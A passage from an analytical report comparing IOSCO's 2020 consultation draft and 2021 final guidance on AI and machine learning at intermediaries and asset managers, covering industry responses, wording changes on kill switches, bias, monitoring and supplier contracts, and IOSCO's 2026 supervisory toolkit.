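Both points are sound, but they are reasons to extend regulation to more firms, which in many countries would probably require a change in the law. They don't show that regulated firms need less guidance. GFMA itself gave unregulated firms as an example of a gap that regulators might address in a targeted way.

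### Support for dedicated guidance

BVI welcomed IOSCO's plan to give supervisors guidance on AI. It expected the guidance to create a common understanding and leave firms less room to exploit differences between countries' rules. Like GFMA, it wanted international coordination, and it asked regulators to examine any additional requirements carefully to avoid blocking useful innovation.

BVI wrote that it fully supported IOSCO's approach to suppliers because strict outsourcing rules already applied to asset managers. MFA cited existing rules on suppliers as a reason to reject the measure. Repeating a rule for AI has little effect on a firm that already complies, so the disagreement may have been more about whether the guidance would later grow into a separate set of rules.

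The two associations' views were closer on skills. BVI thought it nearly impossible for compliance and risk staff to follow the inner workings of complex algorithms, but believed they could understand an algorithm's basic operation, its suitability for the task and how robust it was to changes in the data.

BVI also gave one of the better arguments for guidance specific to AI. It wanted firms to ask whether developers had tried numerous models until one seemed to work, or had built a model on data from one period and tested it on another. If a firm tries 1,000 worthless trading models, each with a 1% chance of looking profitable on past data by luck, about ten will look profitable. An ordinary software test could miss this problem, because each program runs as its developers intended. Statisticians knew about the problem long before ML, but ML makes it easy to try many models.

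The Hong Kong respondents strongly agreed that AI created new opportunities and risks, and supported proportionate regulation. They wanted IOSCO to avoid accidentally discouraging innovation and to encourage firms to use AI for regulatory compliance. They also asked for guidance on the factors that determine proportionality, especially for disclosure to clients.

GLEIF answered only the question about missing risks. It agreed that supervisors should discuss whether they needed minimum standards for explaining and tracing what algorithms do, and suggested comparing different providers' algorithms. Its main proposal was wider use of the identifier it promotes. According to its research, financial firms used four identifiers on average for their corporate clients, which made the data less reliable. GLEIF had an interest in this solution, but a common identifier could also help regulators see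 which firms depend on the same supplier.

The Hong Kong respondents recommended keeping a "human-in-the-loop" to make AI fair, accountable and transparent. GFMA generally supported human oversight but saw exceptions. For example, a firm may need to stop staff from overriding a system that detects money laundering, because the person overriding it could be the one committing the crime. MFA had relied on the idea that people decide what to do with a program's answer. In GFMA's example, the firm takes that decision away from the person using the program, so human control cannot be a general reason for leaving AI to the existing rules.

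## What changed between the draft and the final guidance

IOSCO kept all six measures in its final report of September 2021. Regulators still "should require" Measures 2, 3 and 4, and still only "should consider" requirements under Measures 1, 5 and 6. IOSCO did not exempt hedge funds, although MFA had argued that they needed none of the measures. Most of the changes are to single words and short phrases, and most give firms more discretion.

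The evidence behind the measures hardly changed. IOSCO again described AI at asset managers as being in its "nascent stages", in nearly the same words as the consultation report. It added the EU's proposed AI law of April 2021 to an annex, but in the paragraph just above, it still described feedback on an earlier set of European guidelines as due "in early 2020".

### The main changes in wording

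The requests in the table come from GFMA's letter, which is the most useful for this comparison because it suggested replacement wording for several passages. The final wording is from Chapter 6 of the final report, where IOSCO sets out the measures in full.

| Subject | Draft, June 2020 | Request | Final, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier contracts (Measure 4) | "sanctions for poor performance" | "rights and remedies" | "rights and remedies for poor performance" |
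| Monitoring after launch (Measure 2, explanation) | "on a real-time basis" | Accept that real-time monitoring may be unnecessary or impractical | "on a continuous basis" |
| Kill switch (Measure 2, explanation) | Firms should have one | "appropriate controls", such as caps and floors | Firms should have one "where appropriate" |
| Senior sign-off (Measure 1) | A suitably senior person with relevant skills | Let managers who already oversee technology cover AI | The role may go to someone already overseeing technology or data |
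| Data controls (Measure 6) | "prevent biases" | Mitigate the risk without having to remove all bias | "minimise biases" |
| Cleaning data sets (Measure 6, explanation) | Remove "biases" | "unjustifiable bias" | Remove "unjustifiable biases" |
| Proportionality | Activity, complexity, risk and impact | None on this point | Adds the AI's "degree of autonomy" |
| Definition of AI | Mass data, computing resources and machine learning | A definition based on what AI systems do | The study of making computers "mimic human decisions to solve problems" |

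GFMA's influence is clearest in two of these changes. "Rights and remedies" is its exact phrase, and "unjustifiable" is unusual enough that it probably came from the same letter. The evidence is weaker for "continuous", because that word was already in Measure 2 and IOSCO may have just made the explanation match. Up to 16 of the 22 respondents remain unidentified, and some of them may have asked for the same changes. MFA also objected to "sanctions", partly because they could damage a firm's relationship with its supplier.

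### What the new wording allows

IOSCO does not define "continuous". Under Measure 2, it reports that a few respondents expected the word not to require real-time testing and monitoring, but it does not say whether they were right. In the earlier invented example, the broker's trading software was costing clients an extra $18,000 a day after the market turned. A live alarm could limit the loss to $9,000 by midday, an end-of-day check would let it reach $18,000, and a check every five trading days could let it reach $90,000. A firm could call any of the three continuous. A regulator that applied proportionality would probably want the live alarm here but accept a slower check on software that reads photo IDs.

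IOSCO similarly qualified its guidance on kill switches. GFMA had argued that a kill switch suits algorithmic trading but not every use of AI, and that caps, floors or other guardrails might work instead. IOSCO added "where appropriate" but left out the alternatives, so a firm that decides against a switch isn't told what to use instead.

GFMA had asked IOSCO to confirm that managers already in charge of technology could be responsible for overseeing AI. IOSCO granted slightly less, allowing those managers to sign off new systems and to help senior managers with oversight. It added that a firm could draw on skills elsewhere in its global or regional group, which would help a small subsidiary of an international bank.

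IOSCO also tightened Measure 1 in two places. The person signing off now needs "relevant and current" skills, so a manager who last worked with models ten years ago might not qualify. The firm's controls should now cover a model's underlying data as well as the model itself. GFMA did not request either change in its letter.

In Measure 4, IOSCO changed "sanctions" to "rights and remedies", which is clearer because regulators usually use "sanctions" for penalties that an authority imposes. A right to end the contract might now be enough to satisfy the measure, and MFA had described dropping bad suppliers as normal practice. IOSCO also added "where appropriate" before the sentence on performance indicators and remedies. This addition probably matters more in practice, especially for small brokers with little bargaining power. But in the explanation below the measure, IOSCO still calls for performance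 indicators and "suitable recourse" without that qualification.

The new wording on bias is easier for firms to meet but harder to supervise. "Minimise" is more realistic than "prevent", and "unjustifiable" is sensible in principle, since, as GFMA pointed out, a lender has to distinguish between clients who can repay and clients who can't. The difficult cases are variables such as postcode, which might help predict default but also stand in for ethnicity. IOSCO tells firms to look for such combinations but gives no test for when using one is justified.

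Autonomy was a useful addition to the proportionality principle. The same model can suggest trades to a portfolio manager or send the orders itself, and the second use leaves people less chance to catch a mistake. GFMA's list of seven factors did not include autonomy, so the idea probably came from another respondent or from IOSCO. The Hong Kong respondents had asked for guidance on the factors that determine proportionality, but their published summary does not show whether they suggested autonomy.

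### The new definitions

IOSCO's draft contradicted itself by describing machine learning both as a component of all AI and as just one kind of AI. IOSCO removed this contradiction in the final guidance, which defines AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", or more simply as the study of methods for making computers mimic human decisions. It defines machine learning as a subset of AI in which programs learn from experience "without being explicitly programmed to do so".

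The final definition of machine learning is much better than the two in the draft. It covers a model that estimates the chance of default, which the draft's "sequence of actions" did not. The definition of AI is less successful because it describes a field of study rather than a system a broker could deploy. IOSCO lists learning, reasoning, planning, perception, language understanding and robotics as tasks that AI includes, but doesn't explain whether a system must perform one of them to count as AI.

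GFMA had asked IOSCO to state that the guidance excluded software that only follows fixed rules, including "robotic process automation", which repeats routine office tasks such as copying data between systems. IOSCO did not, and its new definition of AI may even cover some of that software. The final definition drops the draft's requirement that AI include machine learning, and a robo-adviser that applies fixed rules to a client's questionnaire arguably mimics a human adviser's decision. A regulator could therefore reasonably apply the guidance to it. The measures refer to "AI and ML" together, which leaves unclear whether they cover AI without machine learning.

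IOSCO also left its mistaken description of reinforcement learning unchanged, including the reference to clusters. It deleted the draft's explanation of inductive reasoning but still used the term in the chapter on firms' uses of AI.

### Requests that IOSCO refused

Apart from the exclusion of rule-based software, GFMA failed to get several other changes:

- GFMA wanted proportionality to be a measure in its own right. IOSCO left it as a principle that applies to all six. This may make little difference, since the principle already covers everything a seventh measure would.
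- It proposed rewriting Measure 5 so that regulators "should permit firms to consider" how much to disclose. MFA also wanted managers to have discretion. IOSCO kept the decision with regulators, although the explanation still asks firms to consider how much detail clients need.
- It argued that firms should look for signs that a data set is unrepresentative, which is easier than proving that it is representative. IOSCO kept the instruction to ensure that the data represent the target population.
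- It wanted firm size to be irrelevant to proportionality. The draft described size as not the only factor, and IOSCO changed this to "only one factor", which if anything confirms that size counts.
- It suggested renaming the ethical theme of "human autonomy" as human control or oversight, because IOSCO was describing people's power over a model. IOSCO kept the old name.
- It complained that the chapter on firms' responses to risk omitted technical controls such as model risk management. IOSCO added a passage on client disclosure to that chapter but nothing on those controls.

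Of the GFMA requests that IOSCO refused, the one on disclosure mattered most for clients. GFMA wanted each firm to judge how much its own clients needed to know, and thought a simple notice that a process uses AI would often be enough. IOSCO's version requires the regulator to make that decision, though it can still accept such a notice.

IOSCO's decision to reject GFMA's point about representative data seems harder to defend. A firm can find gaps by comparing the ages, incomes and locations in its data with those of its intended customers, but it can't prove that no other gap exists. In practice, a supervisor would probably ask to see the comparison, so firms may do similar work under either version.

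### How accurately IOSCO reported the comments

IOSCO did not name respondents in the feedback statement, but some of its sentences can be recognised from their submissions. On disclosure, IOSCO reported the view of "one respondent" that the guidance should let firms weigh the risks and choose their own level of detail, "rather than mandating a single standard", but did not respond to it. The wording is almost identical to a sentence in GFMA's submission.

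IOSCO treated MFA's letter similarly, and cut one sentence in a way that obscured its meaning. MFA had compared compliance and risk staff with a research scientist. IOSCO copied the start of the sentence but left out the scientist, so its version refers to "the same level of understanding" without saying who the staff are being compared with. The sentence also follows one about senior managers, so MFA appears to be writing about them.

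IOSCO then added that the final report reflects this feedback, but it is hard to see where. The text of Measure 3, under which compliance and risk staff should be able to "understand and challenge" the algorithms, is unchanged. The guidance does not include MFA's alternative, that these staff should understand a tool's objective and how it should generally behave.

IOSCO weakened one sentence in the explanation. In the draft, it was "essential" for firms to have the right skills internally, but in the final version, regulators "should consider requiring" them. This is newly inconsistent with the measure just above, which uses the firmer "should require". A regulator that decided against a skills rule could cite the explanation, but it would not be following the measure.

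The feedback statement is also unreliable on the risks the draft supposedly missed. IOSCO lists three that respondents raised: outsourcing practices, the quality of data sets, and ethical issues around diversity and inclusion. Outsourcing and data quality were already two of the draft's six areas of risk. IOSCO writes that it revised Chapter 3 in response, but the additions are in Chapter 4. The main ones are that firms may depend on a few suppliers with AI expertise and may struggle to find enough data to train a model. IOSCO added a single clause on diversity and inclusion.

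Respondents told IOSCO that regulators might need further guidance as supplier relationships became more complex. IOSCO replied that it had highlighted the risk. It referred regulators to its general outsourcing principles, which it had updated in the meantime, but did not write more guidance specific to AI.

IOSCO left some of the comments out of the feedback statement. It doesn't mention that a respondent rejected all six measures, and it doesn't discuss technology-neutral regulation or GFMA's concern about unregulated competitors. It reports the balance of opinion as "most", "some" or "a few", although with 22 responses it could easily have given numbers. Someone who read only the feedback statement would think the industry was happier with the draft than the letters from GFMA and MFA suggest.

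### Two versions of the final measures

The final report contains the six measures twice, in the executive summary (Chapter 1) and in the guidance (Chapter 6). The two versions match only for Measures 2 and 3.

| Measure | Executive summary | Chapter 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Senior management designates someone with the "relevant skill set" | The firm designates someone with the "relevant and current skill set", who may already oversee technology or data |
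| 4 | Contracts should contain performance indicators and remedies | The same, but only "where appropriate" |
| 5(b) | Regulators consider "what type of information" they need from firms | Regulators consider "what disclosures" they need from firms |
| 6 | Data good enough to "prevent biases" | Data good enough to "minimise biases" |

IOSCO only partly updated the summary. Measure 4 in the summary includes "rights and remedies", for instance, but not the qualification that came with it. Most likely, somebody copied the summary from an intermediate draft and didn't update it afterwards.

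Chapter 6 is the better text to follow because it includes the explanations and is consistent with the changes IOSCO described elsewhere. But IOSCO does not state which version prevails, and many readers of a long report stop at the summary. The difference is trivial for Measure 5, but for Measure 6 it could affect how strictly a regulator words a rule, and for Measure 4 a small firm could lose the flexibility that IOSCO added after the consultation.

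### The 2026 supervisory toolkit

IOSCO published a survey-based report on the subject in March 2025 and a toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026. In the toolkit's announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), IOSCO says the toolkit builds on the 2021 guidance and the 2025 report. The toolkit is also non-binding. It covers generative AI and AI agents as well as older machine learning, and applies to any firm that IOSCO's members supervise, not just intermediaries and asset managers.

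According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), the toolkit has three layers. The first lists areas that may need a supervisor's attention. The second provides more detailed tools, including questions for firms, on governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting. The third suggests indicators for tracking how widely firms use AI and ways to collect the data.

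The topics of governance, suppliers and disclosure in IOSCO's later supervisory toolkit correspond closely to Measures 1, 4 and 5 of the 2021 guidance. Recordkeeping is much more prominent in the toolkit than in the 2021 guidance, where it amounted to an audit trail under Measure 1 and some documentation under Measure 3. According to XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026), the toolkit calls for inventories of a firm's AI systems and logs of their outcomes. These records would help compliance teams that cannot tell which parts of their firm rely on AI, a problem IOSCO had found at some firms before 2020.

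XBRL International, which promotes a standard format for business data, also reports that firms should show their data are good enough to "prevent bias". This may be XBRL International's paraphrase, but if the phrase is IOSCO's, the older wording remains despite the correction in Chapter 6.

Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's Director for Standards Development, said in the IA's *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), a podcast for British investment managers, that IOSCO had concluded the approach in its earlier guidance still suited more complex AI. Principles such as governance and transparency had not changed, she said, but the questions to ask had. One new risk she cited was hallucinations, the invented answers that generative AI can produce.

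Two of her remarks relate to wording that IOSCO had softened in 2021. She said supervisors would still expect a firm to have systems that can "kill" its AI if necessary, and did not limit this to particular uses. She also said a firm cannot use a contract to shift responsibility to a supplier. The firm may negotiate remedies for poor performance, but its regulator will still hold it accountable and will want to see how it chose the supplier and monitors the model.

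The third layer adds detail to the second half of Measure 5, which left regulators to consider what information they needed without giving them a list. IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) suggests, among other things, sector-wide surveys of firms' AI inventories, investments in AI and dependence on particular suppliers. Such a survey could reveal how many brokers use the same trading software. However, IOSCO found that supervisors seldom use surveys and that only a few have tools for real-time monitoring.

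National regulators that cite the 2021 measures are harder to find, although Debevoise had expected the guidance to become a reference point for them. In June 2026, the Central Bank of Ireland published a notice, *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026), telling firms about the toolkit and about an IOSCO survey of industry practices that was open until 26 June. The notice publicised IOSCO's newer work but did not make any of it a rule. Even a national rule with similar wording would not be enough to show IOSCO's influence, because IOSCO had based the 2021 measures partly on what several regulators already expected.
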